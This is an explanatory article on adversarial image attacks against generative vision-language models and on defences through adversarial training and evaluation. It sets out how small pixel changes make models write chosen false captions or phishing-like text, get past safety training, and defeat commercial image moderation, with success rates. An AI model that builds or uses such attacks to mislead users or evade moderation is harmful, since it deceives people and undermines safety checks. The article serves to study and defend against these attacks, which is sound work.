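# Keeping generative vision-language models faithful under attack: adversarial training and checks on their outputs

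## What does it mean for a vision-language model to stay faithful under attack?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Generative VLMs produce text, images or both. For example, they can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. An output is faithful when it is supported by the input and follows the safety rules set by the model's developers.

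An attacker can break a model's faithfulness with changes to an image that a person would hardly notice. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, took a photograph that OpenFlamingo, an open-source VLM, captioned as a herd of horses grazing in a field. After they changed each pixel value by at most one step on the 0–255 scale, the model described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly, by optimisation, to make a model err.

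### From a picture to a sentence

Much of the research on defences uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), because its parts are public and simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the version that most robustness papers test.

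Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 the photograph of the horses and asks which animals are in it. The model's image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder divides the 336 × 336 pixel input into a 24 × 24 grid of squares, each 14 × 14 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the squares around it. This produces 576 vectors, the count that *Visual Funnel* (2025) gives for this model. A small two-layer network, called the projection layer, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes these 576 "visual tokens" together with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words.

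Vicuna writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to question $q$ about image $x$ is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

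If each of the five tokens in a correct answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Each token's probability depends on the image and the tokens before it. Training minimises the loss $L$, which is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability. This loss is a sum with one term per token, whereas an image classifier's loss has a single term for its one label. $L$ rises as the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability.

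In the 7-billion-parameter version, the image data passes through 24 encoder layers, the projection and 32 language-model layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Every operation between the pixels and the token probabilities is differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change in any pixel would raise or lower the probability of any word. Attackers exploit this property, which developers need to train the model.

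The training recipe also helps attackers. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection layer, on about 600,000 image–caption pairs, and then trained the projection and the language model together on questions with model answers. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen throughout, so a LLaVA model uses an image encoder that anyone can download. An attacker can study that encoder without knowing anything about the rest of the system.

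Other VLMs connect the image encoder to the language model differently. OpenFlamingo adds layers that let its language model attend to the image features, and InstructBLIP compresses the image into 32 learned query vectors. In all of these models, an encoder processes the image before it can affect the text.

Models that generate pictures share the input side of this design but differ at the output. Some predict image tokens one after another, much as LLaVA predicts words, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a representation of the prompt. A diffusion model has no product of word probabilities to attack, and its training loss measures how well it predicts the noise. An attacker can still tamper with the prompt or with a picture the user supplies for editing. Faithfulness is harder to score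 for generated pictures because many different pictures can satisfy the same prompt, while a question about horses has only a few acceptable answers.

### False answers, harmful answers and ordinary mistakes

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack by their goal. Misleading attacks produce an answer that is factually wrong but looks harmless, while jailbreaking attacks get past the model's safety training and draw out toxic or prohibited content.

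Schlarmann and Hein studied a scenario in which the user is honest and the picture comes from a malicious third party. They made OpenFlamingo caption ordinary photographs with "Please reset your password" and "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". Neither sentence is toxic, so a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether an input or output is harmful, would probably let both through. The user has no reason to be suspicious either, because the picture looks normal and the model is usually right.

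In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the user, who knows the image is doctored. The change therefore doesn't need to be invisible and can be larger. Schlarmann and Hein limited their invisible attacks to 1/255 and 4/255, while the jailbreak studies they cite allowed 16/255 or more, or set no limit. If a defence tuned to small changes does well against false captions, that may be little evidence that it works against jailbreaks.

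VLMs also make things up when nobody has attacked them. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define object hallucination as output that mentions objects inconsistent with the image or absent from it. They asked the original LLaVA for short captions of unaltered photographs, and 32.7% of the captions contained at least one such object. A slightly different instruction, asking for a brief description, raised the figure to 62.7%. Across four models, roughly half of the objects invented for an image were among the ten most frequent in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that is the source of much of the models' training data. The models also tended to add objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture.

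A false sentence therefore does not prove an attack. In an experiment, researchers can compare the model's answers to the original and altered images and attribute the difference to the attacker. A defender who receives a picture from the web has no original to compare it with, and so cannot rule out that the giraffe in the caption is an ordinary error.

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

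Robustness is always relative to a particular attacker, which the threat model defines. Its central number is the perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. An ordinary colour image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124, a shift of less than 2% of the scale.

The limit ε applies to each value separately, so although each change is small, the attacker may change all 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 picture at once and in any pattern. The constraint is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where δ is the whole set of changes and the norm is the size of the largest single change. This rule is a convention that makes experiments comparable. Real attackers can also crop a picture or paste words into it, and a score at 4/255 does not measure how well a model withstands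 those attacks.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with an open model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the model many times or build the image against a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target. White-box attacks can be much more effective. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small photographs that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred images. In many attacks on VLMs, the attacker knows the public CLIP encoder but not the rest of the model, which Kadvil and colleagues call gray-box access.

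Papers do not always use "white-box" and "black-box" in the same way. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the architecture, weights and gradients but does not know what the defender does to the image when the model is used. By the usual definition, that attacker has white-box access to the model. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and many defences look much weaker against one.

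In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong output, and so chooses the δ within the budget that maximises $L(x+\delta, q, y)$, making the correct answer as unlikely as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output a chosen sentence ŷ, and so minimises $L(x+\delta, q, \hat{y})$ instead. Targeted attacks are harder because the model has to produce every word of ŷ.

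### Finding the worst change, and training against it

The standard tool for both is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image, or from a random point near it, and repeats one step many times:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x^{(k)}, q, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that raises the loss for every pixel value. θ stands for the model's weights. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any value that has left its permitted range. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, four steps bring the earlier red value of 120 to 124 if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would make it 125, so the projection returns it to 124. For a targeted attack, the plus sign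 becomes a minus and ŷ replaces y.

Researchers now mostly test with stronger variants of PGD. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size automatically, so the attacker sets only the number of iterations. Malik and colleagues use APGD-Ensemble, which they run against several correct answers for each image instead of one. They then repeat the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

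Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem for classifiers, and the version for a VLM differs only in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x+\delta, q, y) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training examples. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change to the image that increases the loss most. The outer step keeps that attacked image fixed and adjusts the weights to make the correct answer likely again. The search then starts over on the next batch, using the updated weights.

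If the formula's inner step found the worst allowed change and the loss there were small, no allowed change could fool the model on that example. PGD can't guarantee this, because it climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and there might be a higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks all had similar heights. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their networks classified handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so the result may not hold for a model with billions of weights that writes sentences.

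The search also takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues use three PGD steps per training batch, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole model, so one weight update takes roughly four such passes instead of one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Double Visual Defense* that the added compute is often five to ten times that of ordinary training. This is the main reason many researchers harden only the image encoder or train only briefly on attacked images.

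Adversarial training trains a single network on images that a search procedure has altered to mislead it. The search procedure has no weights of its own and learns nothing from one image to the next. Despite the name, the method is unrelated to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. In a GAN, a generator makes pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The goal of training a GAN is to produce the generator, whereas the altered images in adversarial training have no use after the training step.

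### How researchers keep score

Clean performance is a model's score on unaltered inputs, and robust performance is its score on attacked ones. A defence has to be judged on both, because a model that ignored images would be immune to adversarial ones but would do poorly on clean inputs.

The usual measure for captions is CIDEr. *CIDEr* (2014) scores a generated caption by the short runs of words it shares with several human captions of the same image. Runs that are common across the dataset, such as "a man in", count less than rare, informative ones. Scores start at zero and can exceed 100, and higher is better. As a baseline for a bad score, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled correct COCO captions among the wrong images, which gave about 3. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on clean COCO images, 9.6 under an untargeted attack at 1/255, and 1.7 at 4/255, which is below the score for shuffled captions.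 Because CIDEr measures overlap in wording, a true caption in unusual words can score poorly, and a middling score does not show how much of the caption is false.

Visual question answering (VQA) accuracy is used for short answers. Under the usual rule, an answer earns full marks if at least three of ten human annotators gave it, two thirds of a mark if two did, and a third if one did. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder on VQAv2, a standard VQA dataset, where it scored 75.5% on clean images. At an attack budget of 8/255, the same model scored 26.3% against plain APGD and 0% against APGD-Ensemble. One likely reason for the gap is that an attack on a single correct answer can leave the model giving another answer that annotators also accept. Any figure for robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

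POPE measures object hallucination with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions are about objects that are in the image. For the other half, Li and colleagues choose absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear together with the objects in the image. They call this last set "adversarial", although it involves no attack on the model. Papers on defences mostly run POPE on clean images, to see whether robust training has made a model hallucinate more objects.

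The result is usually an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's yes answers are right) with recall (how many of the objects present it confirms). Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, give the full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial set of 3,000 questions:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present (1,500) | 1,174 | 326 |
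| Object absent (1,500) | 182 | 1,318 |

Precision is 1,174 out of 1,356, or 86.6%, and recall is 1,174 out of 1,500, or 78.3%. The F1 score, $2 \cdot 1174 / (2 \cdot 1174 + 182 + 326)$, is 82.2 out of 100. A model that always said yes would score 66.7, so the useful part of the scale runs from there to 100.

Small differences in POPE scores between papers deserve suspicion. For the same model and question set, Malik and colleagues report 84.9 and the LLaVA-1.5 paper reports 84.2. Jayakumar and Thilak report a lower score, possibly because they ran a compressed copy of the model. They also found that the score fell to 76.1 when they kept the model's outputs and changed only how they read the answer from them. In that test, they compared the scores of two vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no" that the model never produces at that position. None of the six papers they surveyed states which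 method it used.

Targeted attacks are measured by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the output the attacker wanted. Schlarmann and Hein count a success only if the complete target sentence appears in the output. A jailbreak has no fixed target sentence, so a person or a program has to judge whether the text is harmful, and the success rate depends on that judge. The rate also depends on how many iterations the attack runs. At 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein succeeded on 12% of images after 100 iterations of APGD and on 83% after 5,000. A low success rate against a short attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

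Evaluating a check on a model's output requires two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked or harmful cases that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Kadvil and colleagues set the first stage of their detector to flag 5% of clean images. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, and its check catches 95% of the adversarial ones at the same false-positive rate. It flags 95 adversarial images and 4,995 clean ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. This is acceptable in Kadvil and colleagues' system, where a flagged image only goes on to a slower examination, but 5% is a high rate if a flag means that the user gets no answer.

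Defenders can train the model to answer correctly even when an image has been attacked, and they can test its output before anyone relies on it.

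## How does a small change to an image become a false sentence?

An altered image changes LLaVA's answer only if the encoder produces different vectors, the projection layer passes the difference on, and the language model chooses different words because of it. The difference can grow or shrink at each step.

### From pixels to features

The encoder's first operation amplifies a small adversarial change. For each 14 × 14 pixel square of the image, the encoder computes weighted sums of 588 values, three per pixel. Random noise mostly cancels out in such a sum, because about as many of the changes raise it as lower it. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the sum the same way. If the weights are similar in size, the sum then moves about 24 times (roughly the square root of 588) as far as it typically would under random noise of the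 same strength.

Later layers multiply these results by many more matrices, and a matrix does not treat all changes alike. Singular value decomposition describes a matrix $W$ by a set of input directions $v_i$, output directions $u_i$ and singular values $\sigma_i$, with

$$W v_i = \sigma_i u_i$$

The part of a signal along $v_i$ is multiplied by $\sigma_i$. A singular value of 10 makes that part ten times larger, and a value of 0.001 nearly erases it.

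Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, measured these values in the layers outside attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of the matrices had a smallest singular value below 0.001, and 11% to 19% had a largest one above 10. When the team ran an existing attack designed only to make the model's internal vectors differ from the clean ones, the vectors in the feed-forward layers shifted towards the directions that the next matrix nearly erases. An attack the team then built to target those directions damaged the descriptions more than six other attacks did on all three models, at perturbation budgets of only about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255. On Qwen2.5-VL, targeting the most amplified directions did little harm.

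So an untargeted attack may work partly by erasing the horses, leaving the language model to fill in something else. How much this explains is uncertain. The team attributes Qwen2.5-VL's larger losses to its having the highest share of near-zero singular values, but by their own count LLaVA-1.5 has a higher share.

### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker who can control the encoder's output may not need the language model at all. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested how far this goes. They took a source picture and a target picture, and changed the source within a budget so that the encoder $v$ would give similar vectors for both:

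$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \| v(x_{\text{source}} + \delta) - v(x_{\text{target}}) \|^2$$

If this succeeds, the language model receives roughly the same input as it would for the target picture. For untargeted attacks, the team instead maximised the distance from the original picture's vectors. Both versions require full access to the encoder but none to the language model.

In their best-known example, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B describes a picture of a military tank as an ambulance, although no pixel value has changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. That example covers one image and one model, while the main experiment used four open models and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired at random with a target photograph. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the new description matched the target photograph or, for untargeted attacks,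 no longer matched the original.

| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

In every case, it was easy to make a model's output stop matching the image. Making the model describe a specific other image was much harder, even at ε = 0.20 (51/255), which is far above the budgets in most robustness tests.

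Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but their own figures point to a duller explanation.

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an effective search should succeed at least as often with the larger budget. Here the success rate fell slightly as the budget grew, which suggests that the search got stuck. The team ran only 50 iterations, few enough to make a model look safer than it is.

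Attacking the encoder also takes less compute than attacking the full model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the encoder took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the full model had produced nothing after more than 20 minutes.

### What the language model does with a corrupted signal

Many targeted attacks fail even though they change the encoder's output. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to find out why. They had noticed that PGD could push the loss for a chosen caption almost to zero, yet the model still described the picture correctly when generating text freely.

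This can happen because of how attackers compute the loss. They compute each token's term with the earlier tokens of the target caption already in place, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model writes freely, it continues from its own earlier tokens instead. If it starts with "The" where the target has "A", it may never produce the words that the attack made likely after "A". The team calls this mismatch the train/inference gap.

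They attacked 200 photographs from COCO at a budget of 16/255, with the target caption "A coconut.", which the model reads as three tokens. They chose it because a coconut is far in meaning from every object category in COCO. The attack had two stages. The first worked on the visual encoder with no text prompt, and the second refined the image against the full model, with the captioning prompt and teacher forcing. The team then sorted the images by outcome:

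- In 38 images, the first-stage loss fell below 0.5 and the coconut appeared in the model's description. The team calls these susceptible.
- In 9 images, the loss fell below 0.5 but no coconut appeared. These show the train/inference gap.
- In 153 images, the loss stayed at 0.5 or above. The team calls these resistant.

The puzzle that prompted the study therefore concerns 9 of the 200 images. In most of the others, the first stage did not meet its objective.

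Simple pixel statistics did not predict which images were susceptible. A texture measure designed to predict the vulnerability of older image classifiers had a correlation of −0.05 with the first-stage loss, and nine image features together explained about 7% of the loss's variation. The subject of the picture mattered more, with 50% to 67% of the images of trucks and trains susceptible and none of the images of birds or beds.

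The team used the logit lens to follow the signal through the model. A language model has a matrix that turns its final internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has 152,064 tokens here. The logit lens applies this matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, which roughly shows which words would score highest if the model stopped there. The team recorded the rank of "coconut" at each layer, where rank 1 is the top choice, and compared the attacked image with the clean one. A negative number in the table means that the attack moved "coconut" closer to the top.

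| Images | Change in rank after the projection | Change in rank after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38) | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Train/inference gap (9) | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant (50 of the 153) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

After the projection, the attack had moved "coconut" up in all three groups. In the resistant images, this shift reversed at around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28, and by the last layer "coconut" was lower than in the clean versions. If the language model had ignored the corrupted signal, the shift should have faded to zero without reversing. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model suppresses the signal in resistant images and amplifies it in susceptible ones.

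The reversal is the most interesting result in the paper, but the numbers don't support all the conclusions the team draws from it. In the susceptible images, the shift shrank between the projection and the last layer, so "amplifies" seems to be the wrong word. The team also says that the encoder corrupts all images by a comparable margin, yet the shift after the projection was 58% larger for susceptible images than for resistant ones. A simple classifier could also separate the two groups using the vectors entering the language model, with an AUC of 0.858, where 0.5 is chance. The team warns that this figure is partly circular, because the group labels depend on a loss computed from the same representation. Still, it casts some doubt on the conclusion that the language model decides the outcome.

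Suppression is only one possible explanation for the reversal. The attack might instead have made the model more confident about some other object, which would push "coconut" down without any corrective mechanism. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have needed to change the activity in layers 15 to 18 and observe the output, which its tools did not allow. "Coconut" was also a very unlikely word throughout, ranking around 15,224th after the last layer even in the susceptible images.

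The paper reports that the attack fails at the token after "A". At that position, "coconut" ranked 3,488th among possible next tokens for every image, clean or attacked. The team calls this an architectural constant, a tendency of the language model that no image change within the permitted limit could alter.

The identical rank across two hundred different photographs suggests that the measurement did not depend on the picture, since a bed and a truck should make "coconut" unlikely to slightly different degrees. The rank also can't come from the same inputs as the near-zero loss. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its term in the loss is at least 8.2, and the average over three tokens is at least 2.7. The study covers only one model and one target caption, and its claim about a single decisive token needs replication before anyone designs a defence around it.

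### Why attacks on open encoders reach closed models

*The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 as open models that, like LLaVA, use a public, unmodified encoder. Companies that sell access to closed models don't release their encoders, so an attacker has to work with public ones, called surrogates.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that for an attack to transfer from one model to another, the image change must also disturb the second model's encoder, and that disturbance must then alter the text. Much of the attack's effect can be lost between these steps. The team identified the fifth of image squares that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14 and the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5-7B, then divided the number of squares in both sets by the number in either. The result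 was 0.112, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections. The squares that CLIP emphasises on its own therefore did not help predict which ones LLaVA uses when it writes, even though LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model. Squares that a separate method had picked as relevant to a caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's, scoring 0.223.

The team's attack concentrates on those caption-relevant squares. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and an average perturbation budget of 8/255, it spoiled 55.4% of LLaVA's captions, 39.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 41.2% of InternVL3's. The last two models have architectures less like the surrogate's, so their lower rates fit the idea that attacks weaken when transferred between encoders.

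So much probably survives because encoders arrange images in similar ways. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, ignoring rotation and overall scale. Using 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO, they compared the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Some of the strongest matches were between layers before the final one. If two encoders arrange images similarly, a change that moves an image from "horse" towards "giraffe" in one is likely to do so in the other. Earlier attacks mostly matched the target image at the surrogate's final layer alone. The team's attack matches it across several late layers, and it transferred better. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on closed models,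 so the evidence for shared structure there is indirect.

Attacks do not always transfer between models, however. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that image-based jailbreaks did not transfer between 16 open VLMs from one family, while text-based ones could. The paper proposes that an image acts like a disturbance of the language model's internal activations, which differ from model to model, whereas all the models share the same written language. The attack's objective may also matter, because eliciting particular harmful text depends on the details of one language model, while making one picture resemble another depends only on how encoders represent pictures.

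### How exposed are current commercial models?

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that images altered using CLIP and BLIP could mislead other VLMs. AnyAttack (2024) trained a network to generate the alterations, and M-Attack (2025) became the baseline for a series of stronger attacks in 2026. The older methods do worse on recent models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. AnyAttack succeeded on less than 1% of images for every model, while M-Attack's success rate ranged from 21.9% on GPT-5.4 to 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8.

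In August 2026 the same team tested five newer models with its own attack, IAU-FOA, and two other attacks from 2026. Each test used 1,000 image pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
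| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The last column shows results for an attack invented by the team that ran the tests. The results in the other two columns are in a way more convincing, because the team had no incentive to make competing attacks look good, and those attacks still succeeded on more than half of the images for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

"Success" is a loose term here. The commercial model describes both the attacked image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 counts as a success and means roughly that the descriptions share a main subject. Stricter thresholds give much lower rates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that its own attack succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7 at a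 threshold of 0.8. At 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on 3.8% of images for GPT-5.4 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers can often make a closed model name the wrong subject, but this is much less control than Schlarmann and Hein had over OpenFlamingo, which they made output whole sentences of their choosing.

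Success rates also rise with the perturbation budget. Nie and colleagues attacked six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and succeeded on 47.7% of images at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. An attacker who accepts any wrong description needs a smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack, which used three CLIP surrogates, corrupted 81.7% of GPT-5.4's captions.

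Letting a model reason longer before it answers does not reliably help. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, their attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. This is plausibly because the model reasons from the same corrupted image features, so a longer chain of thought can elaborate on the mistake.

The consequences are most serious when a commercial model moderates images. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe pictures, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7%. After the attack, they caught 9.1% and 1.0%. The models sometimes justified their verdict by describing a harmless scene, such as a decorated kitchen when the picture showed violence.

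Processing the image before the model receives it makes the attack less likely to succeed. In tests on 100 image pairs for each of six commercial models, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.5% of images with no defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after DISCO, a learned method for cleaning images. An attacker who tuned the image to work despite DISCO might succeed more often.

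## Why is a model that writes harder to defend than one that assigns labels?

Cleaning an image before the model receives it does not make the model less fragile. Adversarial training changes the model, but researchers developed it on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. It works for classifiers partly because of conditions that are missing when the output is a sentence.

### One label against a string of words

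CLIP can act as a classifier. It compares the picture with a short text for each category, such as "A photo of a horse", and picks the closest match. If $f_k(x)$ is the score of category $k$ and $y$ is the right category, the loss is

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

When a classifier's cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, it gives the right label a probability above one half, so it can't choose any other label. A defender who keeps the loss below that level for every permitted change to the image therefore keeps the answer right.

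The loss for a sentence is the sum of one term per token. Suppose the correct caption is "Two horses graze in a field", each word is one token, and the model gives each of the six a probability of 0.9. The loss is 6 × 0.105, or 0.63. If an attacker lowers the probability of "horses" to 0.01 and leaves the other five words alone, the loss rises to 5.13, or 0.86 per token, and the model writes "Two giraffes graze in a field". The loss would be the same if the model gave every correct word a probability of 0.425, even though each might still be its top choice.

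The loss also doesn't show where the lost probability went, so a defender can't tell from a sentence's loss whether the sentence is true. If the model now ranks "ponies" above "horses", the loss is still 5.13, yet the caption is roughly true. In a 50-token description, one false word would raise the average loss only from 0.11 to 0.20 per token. Training can still work, because "horses" accounts for 4.61 of the 5.13 and the weight update will mostly correct that word.

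The defender also cannot require a very low loss, because a photograph of horses has many correct captions. If a perfect model divided its probability evenly among five of them, each would have a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 1.61.

A model that writes is also harder to test. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP's labels with two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard test for classifiers. One of them pushes a wrong label's score above the right one's, which requires a list of labels to choose from. Written answers have no such list. When the team attacked LLaVA's short answers, it picked two wrong answers to aim for, "Maybe" and "Word".

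Each token also becomes input for the next. Once the model has written "giraffes", it chooses later words to fit, so a single wrong noun can lead to a whole invented scene. Adversarial training gives the model little practice at recovering from such an error. The training loss, like the attacker's, uses teacher forcing, so during training the model is always given the correct earlier words. It learns to write "graze" after "horses" on an altered image, but not what to write after it has mistakenly written "giraffes".

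The text a model writes under attack is usually fluent. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a parked motorcycle to make several models write "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." One hardened model wrote instead that a Sellwood sign was on the side of the road. The attack failed to produce its target text, but the caption was still false and sounded plausible.

An encoder's accuracy at assigning labels can be a misleading guide to how well a model using it will write. Schlarmann and colleagues compared the ordinary CLIP encoder with TeCoA, a version fine-tuned to give attacked images the right label from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. On clean ImageNet pictures, TeCoA was right 75.2% of the time and CLIP 74.9%, so the fine-tuning did not seem to reduce accuracy, though this test favors TeCoA because it was trained on ImageNet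 labels. But when TeCoA replaced CLIP in LLaVA, the caption score on clean COCO images fell from 115.5 to 88.3, a loss of almost a quarter that the ImageNet test alone would not have revealed.

### Why attack success is not enough

A model that ignored its pictures would be useless, but its attack success rate would be 0% because it would never write the attacker's sentence. Real defences can also make a model rely less on its pictures. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report both the caption score and the success rate of a targeted attack, using six target sentences and ten COCO images per sentence. They compared TeCoA, FARE (a version of CLIP fine-tuned to keep its original output vectors under attack) and their own models, ΔLLaVA and Δ²LLaVA⁸. ΔLLaVA uses an encoder that the team trained on attacked images from the start, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ adds adversarial training of the whole model.

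| LLaVA version | CIDEr at 4/255 | Attack success at 4/255 | CIDEr at 16/255 | Attack success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |
| TeCoA | 65.2 | 0% | 21.9 | 26.7% |
| FARE | 80.4 | 0% | 8.0 | 65.0% |
| ΔLLaVA | 121.1 | 0% | 18.3 | 55.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 107.8 | 0% | 37.0 | 3.3% |

At 4/255, the four hardened models look equally good by success rate, but their caption scores differ. ΔLLaVA described the attacked pictures about as well as clean ones, while TeCoA scored little more than half as much. At 16/255, TeCoA would rank above ΔLLaVA by success rate alone, although both wrote poor captions.

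The TeCoA model clearly uses the picture, though it seems to extract less information from it than ordinary LLaVA does. In Wang and colleagues' paper, it scored 94.0 on clean COCO images, while captions shuffled among the wrong images score about 3. On POPE, the yes-or-no test for invented objects, its average F1 score was 75.0, against 85.9 for ordinary LLaVA and 66.7 for a model that always answers yes. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA resists the stronger attack because it tends to write without regard to the picture, but this is probably too strong.

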